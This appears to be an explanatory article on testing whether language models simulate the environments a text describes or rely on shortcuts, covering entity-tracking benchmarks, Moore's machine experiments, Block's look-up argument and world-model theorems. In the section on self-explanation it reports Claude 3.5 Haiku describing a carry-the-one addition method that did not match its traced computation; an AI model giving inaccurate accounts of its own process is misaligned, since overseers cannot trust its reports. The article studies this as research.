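# How to test whether a language model simulates the environment it describes or relies on shortcuts

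## What counts as simulating a described environment, and what counts as a shortcut

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of writing to predict how a text continues. It can answer questions about situations that exist only in the text it is given, such as who holds the key, which door is locked, or how much is left in the beaker. Researchers disagree about how it gets these answers right. It might build a small internal copy of the situation and update it as the text reports events, or it might use rules that work on most texts without tracking the situation at all. To tell these apart by experiment, we first need to define what would count as each.

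In a story about seven boxes, Box 0 holds an apple, Box 1 a peach, Box 2 a clock and a jar, and Boxes 3 to 6 a television, a brain, a book and a pin, respectively. Somebody puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2, and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 now contains the peach, the watch and the apple. The example comes from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses a set of such stories that Kim and Schuster published in 2023.

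The described environment consists of the boxes, their contents and the events that change them. Its state at a given moment is everything that affects what can happen next, which here is the location of each object. A transition rule determines the next state from the current state and an event. For example, moving the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 changes the contents of those two boxes and leaves the other five unchanged.

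### Five ways to the same answer

A model could have memorized the answer if the same story and question occurred in its training text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe an extreme case, a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Memorization could answer few of the questions about boxes, because the stories of Tang and colleagues draw on 100 objects, and putting one object into each of seven boxes already allows about 80 trillion different openings.

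A model that uses retrieval works out what a box contains only when it reaches the question, instead of keeping a running account as it processes the story. If the question names Box 1, the model gathers the phrases about Box 1 (the peach was there, the watch went in, the apple came over) and discounts any object that another phrase takes out again. Tang and colleagues conclude that the language models they studied answer in roughly this way. This procedure is harder when the order of events matters. If somebody removes the watch and later puts it back, the phrases conflict, and the model needs some way to determine which came last.

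A large collection of local rules might also be enough to answer questions about a story. One rule could be that an object stays where the opening sentence put it unless its name appears again. Another could be that an object named after "remove" is left out of the answer. Each rule gives the right answer for many stories. Andreas (2024), in the recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models*, discusses stories in which somebody pours coloured liquids between beakers. Assuming that nothing ever changes in these stories gives the right state for 63 per cent of the objects. Machine-learning systems have long relied on shortcuts like these, and Mitchell (2025) describes some examples in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. One network tended to class photographs of skin lesions as malignant when they included a ruler, because rulers and malignant lesions tended to appear together in its training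 photographs. A language model that seemed good at judging whether one sentence implies another relied on cues such as how many words the two shared, and did far worse once those cues stopped helping.

Combining events in parallel is different because it uses the correct rule for every event. Suppose somebody swaps the contents of Boxes 1 and 2, then of 2 and 3, then of 1 and 3, then of 1 and 2 again, and the apple starts in Box 1. One can merge the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, which moves the contents of Box 1 to Box 3, and independently merge the last two, which move the contents of Box 3 to Box 2. Joining the two results puts the apple in Box 2 without computing where it was after the third swap. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, call this the associative algorithm, because it relies on the grouping making no difference, so that a₁a₂a₃a₄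 = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄). It is fast, taking two rounds of merging for four events and ten for a thousand.

Finally, the model could update a state event by event. It would start with the full list of seven boxes, add the watch to Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2, move the apple, and read the answer from the resulting list. In the four-swap story, it would place the apple in Box 2, then Box 3, then Box 1, then Box 2.

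### Which of these are simulation

In the strict sense, a model simulates an environment only if it updates the state event by event. It holds a state, applies the transition rule to it, and then applies the rule again to the result, so it uses the state after the second event to compute the state after the third. Li, Guo and Andreas likewise reserve "step-by-step 'simulation'" for this sequential procedure. At the other extreme, hardly anyone would call retrieving a stored answer a simulation.

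Parallel combination is hard to classify. If carried out without error, it gives the right answer for any sequence of events, familiar or not, so it is more than a trick that happens to work. But its intermediate results are, as Li, Guo and Andreas put it, maps from initial to final states, not the states themselves. Similarly, a physicist can use a formula to calculate where a thrown ball will land, correctly accounting for the dynamics without tracing the ball's path. Whether to call this simulation depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know if the model's answers will hold up on unfamiliar stories can treat it as equivalent to stepping through the events one at a time, but this doesn't work for someone who hopes to read from the network what it has computed about the middle of the story.

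Retrieval is disputed for another reason. A retrieval procedure that accounts for the order of events and the meaning of each verb does work out the contents of one box, which are part of the state, but it never has the whole state. Andreas doubts that there is a clean line between a very good model of the dependencies between words and a simulator of the situation the words describe.

The line between local rules and simulation is also gradual. Rules that each look only at the text don't track the environment's state. But if each rule takes the previous rule's output as its input, and there are enough rules to cover every case, together they form a transition rule. Real networks may well fall somewhere in between. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think many of them may combine a partial world model with assorted heuristics, and point to a network trained on the board game Othello that seems to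 do so. Li, Guo and Andreas describe a mixture that works for the swapping task. Every swap turns an "even" arrangement into an "odd" one or the reverse, so a model can rule out half of the possible final arrangements by counting swaps, without tracking any object. It can then use parallel combination to identify the correct arrangement among the rest.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

These language models are transformers, whose design restricts where a simulation could take place. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of typically a few dozen layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's vector using the vectors of earlier tokens, and a further calculation then transforms each vector separately. The numbers the model computes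 along the way are its activations. The model uses the last token's final vector to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. One run from input text to prediction is called a forward pass. To write more than one token, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. The model therefore processes the story without access to the question, so any state it builds up at the story's tokens has to cover all seven boxes. If it instead leaves the work until the last token, when the question is available, it only needs to consider Box 1.

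Updating the state one event at a time also limits how many events a model can track in a single forward pass, because each update must happen in a later layer than the one it builds on. In the version that Li, Guo and Andreas sketch, the state after event number *t* is ready at layer *t*, so the procedure can't handle a story with more events than the model has layers. Combining updates in parallel allows much longer stories, because doubling the number of events requires only one more layer. A model that writes out the contents of the boxes after every event avoids the limit altogether, since each written line becomes input to the next forward pass.

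### Tables, maps, orreries and simulators

The five procedures differ in how they compute an answer. Andreas instead sorts models by the questions they can answer, using the solar system as his example. His lecture covers three kinds of model. In her summary of an essay he wrote on the same theme, Mitchell adds a look-up table as a level below those three.

| Model | A question it answers | A question beyond it | A counterpart in the box story |
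|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Any question on a fixed list | Anything not on the list | What is in Box 1, in this exact story? |
| Map | How much farther from the Sun is Saturn than Mercury? | Where will the planets be in three weeks? | What is in Box 1 now? |
| Orrery | How long until the next eclipse? | What if Earth and Mars changed places? | What will Box 1 contain after the next move? |
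| Simulator | What if the Sun were five per cent heavier? | Whatever its physics omits or its computer cannot finish | What if Box 1 had no bottom? |

An orrery is a clockwork model of the planets. Turning its crank moves the planets to their correct relative positions, but the maker has fixed the size and shape of each orbit in the mechanism, so modelling a solar system without Mars would mean taking it apart and rebuilding it. A gravitational simulation calculates the orbits from the forces, so it can model that case without being rebuilt, but it needs much more computing and takes much more work to set up. Andreas treats the difference between such models as a matter of degree, based on how much work each leaves to its user. Mitchell notes that nobody understands well what plays the part of the user when the model is inside a brain or a network.

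The word "simulator" has a stronger meaning on this ladder than in the definition of internal simulation above. An orrery meets the strict sense of that definition because it holds a state and advances it turn by turn, and the box story requires nothing more. A system's place on the ladder also doesn't determine its procedure. A printed almanac, for example, provides the answer to the question about the next eclipse by look-up.

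In 2024 Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries when they generate text ordinarily, and somewhat higher when they have tools or can write out intermediate steps. Mitchell, a little later, thought that how models track who does what in a story might count as orrery-like, but knew of little evidence that they simulate causes in detail. Both were judging the models of that time.

### Representing a state and applying a rule to it

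Much of the research on world models concerns maps. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg have given the idea a precise form. A world in condition *w* produces data α(*w*), say the camera image that a robot vacuum cleaner receives of a living room. The first part of the network turns the data into activations *f*₁(α(*w*)). The network contains a world model if some simple function *g* reads from these activations a simplified description φ(*w*) of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan:

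*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

They add conditions that exclude trivial cases, such as a description already plain in the raw data. They explicitly leave for future work the question of what happens when the robot moves.

That missing half matters most for simulation. If *s*ₜ is the state after *t* events, *e* is the next event and *T* is the transition rule, then *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *e*). A network simulates in the strict sense if its activations hold *s*ₜ and it computes *s*ₜ₊₁ from them by something equivalent to *T*. Being able to read each state from the activations does not establish this, because the network might work out every state afresh from the whole text without using the previous one. Conversely, a model may update correctly once, reliably answering that taking the jar from a box with a clock and a jar leaves the clock, but lose track of the contents after ten such events.

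Ordinary language depends on transition rules more than it seems to. Andreas borrows from dynamic semantics, a tradition in linguistics that treats each sentence as an instruction for updating a picture of the situation. If a story reports that Janet has a toy top and then that she gave it to Jack, Jack now has the top and Janet doesn't, though no sentence states the second fact. Andreas uses such examples to argue for expecting simulation, because a good way to continue a story, and perhaps the only really reliable one, is to infer the state it describes, run that state forward, and put the result into words.

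### Where the question came from

The word "simulator" became common in this debate through *Simulators*, a 2022 essay about GPT-3 and similar models. Its central comparison is between a language model and a law of physics, with the text so far as the state. The model supplies probabilities for the next token, the software adds one token, and the same law then applies to the longer text. This law governs all the characters in the text, even when they have different knowledge and opposing goals.

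All of this describes how text evolves from one token to the next, without specifying how the model computes its probabilities within a single forward pass. A model could continue the box story by retrieval or local rules, and the growing text would still be a simulation in the essay's sense. Some readers took the essay to mean that the network runs an internal copy of the world forward, but that is a separate hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

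People who think language models have an internal model of the world usually argue from how the models are trained. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is quoted by Mitchell as saying that a network that learns to predict the next word accurately in many kinds of text learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world behind them. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues instead that a comprehensive set of idiosyncratic heuristics can predict sequences remarkably well, and that a network trained on Othello moves appears to have learned rules of this kind. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University attributes the success of language models to approximate retrieval from a vast store of training text. In a 2022 survey, researchers in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial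 sense.

Few people in this debate oppose world models as such. Yann LeCun is sceptical about language models, yet Quanta Magazine lists him with Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio among those who consider world models essential for building AI. Some of the disagreement is about which kind of model is at issue. In *Muddles about models*, Marcus disputes a claim about static maps, that language models represent the locations of cities. He objects that the recovered coordinates put dozens of cities in the Atlantic, and that correlation with a location is no substitute for a map. Even if he is right, his objection does not apply to the boxes task, where the only locations are seven labels and the difficulty lies in the changes. A model with the inner world that Sutskever describes could answer peach, watch and apple in that task, and so could a model that retrieves as Kambhampati supposes.

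## Why reading many outputs cannot settle the question

One right answer about Box 1 cannot show whether a model used retrieval or simulation, and ten thousand may not either, depending on how the two procedures are related. Some pairs of procedures give the same answer to every possible text, so no number of outputs can distinguish them. Other pairs disagree only on rare texts, so the outputs that would distinguish them are hard to find and hard to recognize.

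### Procedures that agree on every text

Suppose a text says that a coin is lying heads up and then, among other events, reports each time somebody turns it over. One procedure stores "heads", changes this to "tails" at the first turn, changes it back at the second, and continues this way through the text. Another waits until the end, then counts the turns and answers "tails" if the total is odd and "heads" if it is even. The two procedures give the same answer for any number of turns, because two turns always cancel. Only the first simulates the coin in the strict sense, because the second never represents which face was up partway through.

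Whether counting differs from simulating the coin depends on how the counting works. If the procedure kept only the word "even" or "odd" and switched it at every turn, it would be the same simulation as the picturing procedure, with "even" and "odd" in place of "heads" and "tails". So we can't yet tell whether a model simulates the coin from the claim that it "only tracks parity".

A model could track box swaps by applying them one at a time or by combining them in pairs. In theory, both methods give the same answer for every sequence. But a real network has a limited number of layers, so applying swaps one at a time fails on much shorter stories than combining them does. Errors on very long stories can therefore help show which method the model uses, which correct answers on short stories do not.

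Psychologists met this problem in the 1970s, in a dispute about mental imagery. Some thought that people who imagine an object hold something like a picture of it, while others thought they hold a set of sentence-like statements, or propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural data could not decide between the two, because every experiment tests a representation together with the processes that work on it. A theorist can therefore adjust the processes to make up for a change in the representation.

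Take a theory in which the mind holds a picture *r* and a process *P* rotates it, which gives *P*(*r*). Suppose that a code *f* translates each picture into propositions without losing anything. A rival theory can then say that the mind holds *f*(*r*) and applies a different process,

*P*\* = *f* ∘ *P* ∘ *f*⁻¹

which decodes the propositions, does whatever *P* does, and encodes the result. The outcome is *f*(*P*(*r*)), the same rotated picture in the other code. Whatever answers the picture theory predicts, the rival predicts too. If the theorist is also free to choose how long each process takes, the two theories can agree on reaction times as well.

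*Distinguishing theories of representation* (Hayes-Roth, 1978) argued that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions, and listed five fallacies in his argument. One fairly obvious objection is that the rival theory relies on the picture theory. At every step it unpacks the picture, rotates it, and packs it up again, so it looks like the picture theory with extra steps. That is a good reason to prefer the picture theory, but the reason is simplicity, not anything observed in behaviour. Anderson himself allowed that physiological data might decide the matter. For a language model, the counterpart of physiology is the activations, which researchers can record in full, although more than one explanation can fit those too.

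### Procedures that differ on rare texts

Most shortcuts that people worry about do go wrong somewhere. Consider the rule that an object named after "remove" is left out of the answer. It fails when somebody removes the watch and later puts it back. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this happens in one ordinary story out of 10,000, and that the rule gives the right answer in all the others. If ε is the share of stories on which a shortcut errs, the chance of meeting at least one such error in *N* randomly chosen stories is

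1 − (1 − ε)^*N*

If the shortcut errs on one ordinary story in 10,000 (ε = 1/10,000), a sample of 10,000 stories has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one error that reveals it. A 95 per cent chance takes about 30,000 stories, or roughly 3/ε, so a shortcut that errs a tenth as often takes ten times as many stories to catch. Thirty thousand right answers in a row would be decent evidence that a model errs on fewer than one ordinary story in 10,000, but that barely distinguishes it from the shortcut, which errs on one in 10,000.

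Catching the error isn't enough, because language models also make mistakes unrelated to the shortcut. If a model makes unrelated mistakes in 1 per cent of stories, 30,000 outputs will contain about 300 of them and about three errors caused by the shortcut. A tester who only counts errors would have to distinguish a rate of 1.01 per cent from 1.00 per cent. That would take about four million outputs, enough to shrink random variation, measured as two standard errors, to the size of the gap. The tester would also need to know the exact rate of unrelated mistakes, which nobody knows.

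A reader of the 300 or so errors might notice that three of them involve an object that somebody put back. This could suggest a shortcut, but stories in which objects leave and return are also longer and more confusing than average, so a model that does update a state might also make more errors on them. A reader who suspects this rule can instead write stories for which the rule and state updating give different answers, although this method tests only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

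A rule that is right 9,999 times in 10,000 is good enough for many purposes if the texts stay ordinary. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg observe that the crucial question in these debates is often whether high performance can carry over to inputs unlike those in the test. A different kind of text can make a one-in-10,000 error common. If a warehouse used the model to keep its inventory, for example, people would remove things and put them back all day, so a rule that mishandles those events would often be wrong.

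### Moore's experiments on sealed machines

Edward Moore studied this situation mathematically in his 1956 paper "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines", which is about what an experimenter can learn from a machine without opening it. The machine has a finite number of internal states. At each step it receives an input, moves to a new state that depends on the input and its present state, and produces an output. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. Moore also allowed experiments on several copies of the machine, all starting in the same state, so that the experimenter could try a different input sequence on each.

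Even so, he proved that no finite experiment can identify the machine if the experimenter knows nothing else about it. For any machine and any finite experiment, there is another machine that would have given the same outputs but that a further experiment could distinguish from the first. For example, the second machine could copy the first for as long as the experiment lasts and then do something else. A model using a shortcut that fails only on stories longer than any in the test is a machine of this kind.

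A known bound on the number of states changes the result, because a machine that imitates another only until the experiment ends needs additional states to track how far the experiment has gone. Moore showed that if two machines with *n* states each behave differently at all from given starting states, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. An experimenter who knows *n* can, in principle, find any difference by trying every sequence of that length.

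Telling machines apart by their outputs may be impractical even when the machines are small. Moore used the example of a combination lock. Suppose a lock has ten keys and opens after the right six digits. Each correct digit moves it forward one state and a wrong digit sets it back, so it needs only seven states. An experimenter pressing keys may have to try nearly a million codes to find out whether it differs from a lock that never opens.

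A language model has a bound too, but it is too large to be useful. Suppose a network represents each token with a vector of 4,096 numbers and stores each number in 16 bits. A single vector can then take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values, a number with almost 20,000 digits, and a whole text involves many vectors in many layers. Even faster computers couldn't test sequences as long as the number of states, so any guarantee that requires such tests is unattainable.

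Moore showed that, among all the machines that behave alike, essentially one has the fewest states, at least for machines that can get from any state to any other. Even a complete record of behaviour would identify only this smallest machine, and the machine in the box could have more states. For the coin, the smallest machine has two states, heads and tails. A device that counts turns from zero to three and then starts again has four states, but if it reports "heads" for zero and two and "tails" for one and three, its outputs will always match those of the two-state machine.

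### The look-up machine

Moore's paper appeared in a volume edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who noted in their preface that a machine could in principle have a stored response to everything anyone might put to it. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block developed this idea into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argued against the view that intelligence is only the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. This view refines Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

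Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which at least one party's contributions make sense. The list is finite because English has finitely many words and the conversations last only an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types out its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with all three sentences and repeats the process. The machine will respond sensibly to anything, yet Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list.

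Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We cannot judge the man's own ability from these moves. Block thinks the ordinary concept of intelligence allows for performance to mislead in this way, so whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply that rejects Block's argument as unsound, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. This may be a serious problem for Block's conclusion about the word "intelligence", but it matters less for the question of simulation, which is about the process itself. Searching a list of conversations and updating a state are different processes, whatever we call them.

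### Why a network cannot store every answer, and what that leaves open

Block's argument requires only that the look-up machine be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. He considers the usual objection, that nobody could build the machine, by calculating how many conversations are possible. He starts from an old estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences, then supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences. This makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

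The objection is a strong one for someone studying an actual language model. Suppose that ten moves follow one of the 80 trillion openings of the box story, each taking one object to another box. Each move multiplies the number of possible stories by 42, because any of seven objects can go to any of six other boxes, so there are more than 10³⁰ such stories. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each can store 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is too few to record the location of even one object for each opening. A model that answers such questions reliably must therefore use a method that needs less storage than looking up the whole story.

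But many procedures are compact. To find the apple at the end of one of these stories, a program can search backwards for the last sentence that mentions the apple and report the box it was moved to. This takes a few lines of code and no memory of any other object. The rule is right for all 10³⁰ stories made only of explicit moves, but it fails when a story says that somebody emptied Box 1 into Box 4 without naming what was inside. The size of the network rules out the table but not this rule or a simulator, and if anything the rule takes up less space than the simulator.

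Block also saw that a machine might need only a fairly small store of conversations and a "bag of tricks" to do as well as most people, who misread, lose interest and ramble. He took the tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines. It looks for ranked keywords, so a sentence containing both "father" and "everybody" gets a reply about fathers. It turns "you" into "I" and "me" into "you", and when it finds no keyword it may return to an earlier sentence that contained "my". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A large network has room for far more tricks, and training could find ones that no programmer would think of.

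The argument from size rules out a lookup table by relying on a fact about the network's interior. Nobody can tell from a model's answers that it has a trillion parameters. Block makes a similar point against a proposal to define intelligence as responding sensibly without an explosive amount of search. He says that whoever adds such a condition has accepted that the internal process matters. Deciding between the remaining procedures will take more facts about the interior, or inputs for which those procedures would produce different outputs.

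### What the choices of a competent agent reveal

One theorem seems to contradict this by showing that behaviour alone can reveal an inner model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning a predictive model of how its environment changes, not a static map. The paper contrasts this result with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model and that an intelligent system can do without an internal one.

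The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules and at least two available actions, where the agent always sees the current state and every state is reachable from every other. The agent is a fixed mapping from a history and a goal to an action. A goal can be a chain of sub-goals and can offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a set series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is a permitted failure rate.

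Now let *P* be the true probability that a given action takes the environment from one given state to another. From the agent's choices alone, an outside observer can calculate an estimate *P̂* whose error obeys

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with probability one half and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth if the agent handles goals of depth 101, and within 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Relative to an event's probability, the bound is much weaker for rare events. At depth 101, the error for an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand could be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. Richens and colleagues accept this, saying that an imperfect agent need not learn very unlikely transitions. When outcomes are certain, as in the box stories, the bound is zero.

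The observer gets these estimates by giving the agent goals that amount to a choice between bets. For example, a robot will press a sticky button 100 times, and its goal is to bet correctly on whether the button will work more than 70 times. Its first action commits it to one side of the bet, and a competent robot chooses the more likely side. The observer repeats the offer with a threshold of 71, then 72, and so on. The threshold at which the robot switches sides shows roughly how often the button works.

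Richens and colleagues also tried this on trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The extraction still worked well on average, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. So the result seems to hold even for somewhat incompetent agents, though the environment was very small.

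The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. The same paper proves that even perfect performance by such agents reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. It is not obvious whether a language model is such an agent when it answers a question about Box 1 with a single word, since it isn't steering an environment through a chain of sub-goals. The theorem also requires full observation, while the model has access only to what the text mentions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this restriction.

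Even if a language model met all the theorem's assumptions, the theorem would not show that it runs a simulation. The theorem assumes nothing about how an agent works inside, so it applies both to an agent that plans ahead and to a table that lists a good action for every situation and goal. With the right algorithm, an observer could calculate the same transition probabilities from the actions that either one gives for many separate queries. But no single entry in the table contains this model of the environment, and looking up an entry doesn't involve computing a next state.

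Richens and colleagues write that they have proved that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, meaning its whole pattern of choices, but have not shown that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. They also say that their method recovers the actual dynamics of the environment, up to an error, rather than any subjective model the agent relies on to act. Later summaries can omit these distinctions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to predict how an agent's environment will respond, cites the theorem as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. This is correct if "world model" means information that an observer could recover from the agent's choices, but the theorem does not establish that the agent needs an internal simulator.

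Still, the theorem implies that any system that reliably achieves long and varied chains of goals must use some information about what actions lead to. Sufficiently broad competence would therefore be strong evidence against crude shortcuts, such as relying on the ruler in the photographs of skin lesions, but it would not distinguish a simulator from a large collection of rules that together encode the same transitions.

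### A model's account of its own method

Asking a language model how it reached an answer cannot settle the question, because its explanation is another output. A model that has just named the contents of Box 1 may well write that it went through the moves in order. But it produces this explanation as it produces any other text, and its training texts contain many explanations by people who did go through things in order, so it could write this without having done so itself.

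*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, compares such an account with what the researchers could trace inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model ran two computations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out the final digit from the 6 and the 9, much as a person recalls an entry from a memorized addition table. Together they gave the answer, 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5. When asked how it had done this, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

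The model explained the method schools teach, which gives the right sum for any two numbers, so the answer 95 could not have exposed the mismatch between its explanation and how it added. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and separately learned to add by whatever means gave the right next token.

The comparison has limits. The researchers traced the computation in a substitute network built to approximate the original, so their description of the original is also approximate, though they tested parts of it with interventions. They also examined only one model doing one kind of arithmetic, which can't show how often models misdescribe their own methods. When a model writes its explanation, it can draw on activations left over from the question, so nothing in the architecture prevents an accurate account, and some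 accounts may be accurate. Finding out which ones requires examining the computation independently, which identifies the procedure without the model's account.

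## Controlled text tasks in which shortcuts and simulation give different answers

A tester who suspects that a model uses a particular shortcut can write stories for which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, a model that answers from the last sentence naming an object will get the object's location wrong if somebody later empties the box it is in without naming the contents. A model that used this shortcut nine times in ten would get at best about two of twenty such stories right, so twenty stories can reveal a shortcut that might take tens of thousands of randomly chosen stories to detect. A model that gets all twenty right could still be using another shortcut, which would take different stories to detect.

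### Ways to change a story

Testers can change a story in at least seven useful ways. Each change makes some shortcut fail, but at least one procedure other than event-by-event simulation still works.

| Change | Example | Shortcut it excludes | Procedure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented contents | Box 1 holds a "gallel" | Guessing from which objects and places usually go together | Finding the last sentence that names the object |
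| Unstated consequences | Somebody empties Box 1 into Box 4 | Finding the last sentence that names the object | Tracing the one object in question and ignoring the rest |
| Questions after any event | The story stops after the third of nine events | Relying on how stories usually end | Working out each answer afresh from the whole text |
| Decoy mentions | Somebody considers moving the apple to Box 3 | Answering with the box named nearest to the object | Skipping sentences with words such as "considers" |
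| Events whose order matters | Somebody swaps the contents of Boxes 1 and 2, then of 2 and 3 | Adding up each object's events in any order | Merging neighbouring events in parallel |
| Changed rules | Whatever goes into Box 2 drops through to Box 5 | Habits learned from ordinary stories | Reading "Box 5" for "Box 2", then using an old shortcut |
| Longer series than in training | Forty events instead of ten | Patterns that fit only familiar lengths | Any rule that works at every length, such as finding the last mention |

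Results on longer series need careful interpretation, because simulation can fail on them even when a shortcut would work. If accuracy falls as stories grow, the model may have been updating a state until it ran out of layers, a limit that doesn't apply to searching for the last mention.

Researchers can also easily misjudge which shortcuts a test excludes. It is safer to write each suspected shortcut as a small program, run it on the same stories, and report its score next to the model's. Unmeasured cues can greatly affect a model's score. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) tested whether models that take both images and text can follow objects through a video. Leading models performed near chance when the objects' appearance provided no clues.

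### The boxes benchmark

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023), Kim and Schuster gave models a description of what some boxes contained, followed by a series of operations, and asked them to infer the final contents. The usual version has seven boxes and one to twelve operations. The main problem with this test is that many boxes never change, so a model can answer correctly about them by copying the opening description. If four operations each change one box chosen at random, a given box stays unchanged 54 per cent of the time. A follow-up by Kim, Schuster and Shubham Toshniwal, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), therefore reports scores separately by how many operations affected the box in question.

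Separating shortcuts from simulation has already changed the interpretation of one result. In 2021, researchers reported that they could read the states of entities from a model's activations, as Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) recount in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. Kim and Schuster showed that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

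In the 2023 tests, Flan-T5 and GPT-3 failed to track the contents of the boxes, and only GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI had trained on large amounts of program code, succeeded. Kim and Schuster also fine-tuned a smaller model, T5, on the task. It did worse on the harder versions, but still showed some real tracking with objects that were not in its fine-tuning data and with longer series of operations. The 2024 follow-up found robust tracking in a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion additional tokens of code, and in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens of code. These results are now out of date as a measure of what models can do.

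The benchmark rules out copying as a model's method, but not retrieval. Retrieval can still work when every operation names the objects it moves, and the models that Tang and colleagues examined answer in roughly this way. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, a 2024 paper on a modified network design, includes a version that makes retrieval much harder. In this version, a move never names the objects it carries, a series can have up to 31 operations, and the model must give the contents of all the boxes. Only half the boxes start with anything in them, so each object also moves more often.

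### Ordinary stories with invented words

Drożdż and Heilbron thought the boxes format might understate what models can do, because it reads more like a program than like prose. They wrote short stories about someone tidying a room, at five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects moving among four places. In some versions they replaced the familiar objects with invented words such as "pothlard", or with things that can't be put in a drawer, such as a volcano or justice. They also varied which object they asked about, so that the answer wasn't always the last place mentioned.

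Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were nearly perfect at every level, even though the prompt told them to reply in one word without reasoning. Using different objects changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points in the models tested. On an easier version, which compares the probabilities a model gives to a correct and an incorrect continuation, a model with only 410 million parameters reached human-level accuracy. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that models track objects through the structure of the story, not through associations between words.

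The invented words do support the claim about associations. But after all the changes, the rule of answering from the last sentence that names the object still gives the right answer to every question-and-answer example the paper prints, from the simplest to the most complex. Adding objects and places makes the stories harder for people but never makes the rule fail. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that outputs cannot identify the algorithm, and this rule would produce the same scores without requiring any state.

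The 48 human participants did worse than the large models. When they had to type the answer, their accuracy fell from 87 per cent at the lowest level to 65 per cent at the fourth, the highest they attempted. They had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to respond. Their errors probably don't mean they never pictured the room, so we should be careful about concluding that a model isn't simulating the room when it loses track of a fourth object.

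### Events whose order matters

A rule about the last mention is little use when objects swap places. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) used three small worlds, two of which depend on such swaps. In LinearWorld, three people stand in a line and swap positions in pairs, and the model says whether one person is to the left or right of another. In HandSwap, three people swap what they are holding (an apple, a banana or nothing). In Lights, five switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off. Each experiment used 50 series of ten events, and the researchers asked a question at every point from the opening to the end. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are of historical interest, but the comparisons between tasks are still useful.

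Without instructions to reason, Llama 3 70B got every HandSwap question right after one swap, 58 per cent after two, and 38 per cent after three, which is close to chance with three possible answers. On Lights, it still got 92 per cent right after three presses. This may be because a switch sets a light to "on" or "off" regardless of its previous state, so the last press that affects a room determines the answer. The apple's location after three swaps depends on more than one event. The scores fit a model that looks up the last relevant event, although swaps may just be harder to compute by any method.

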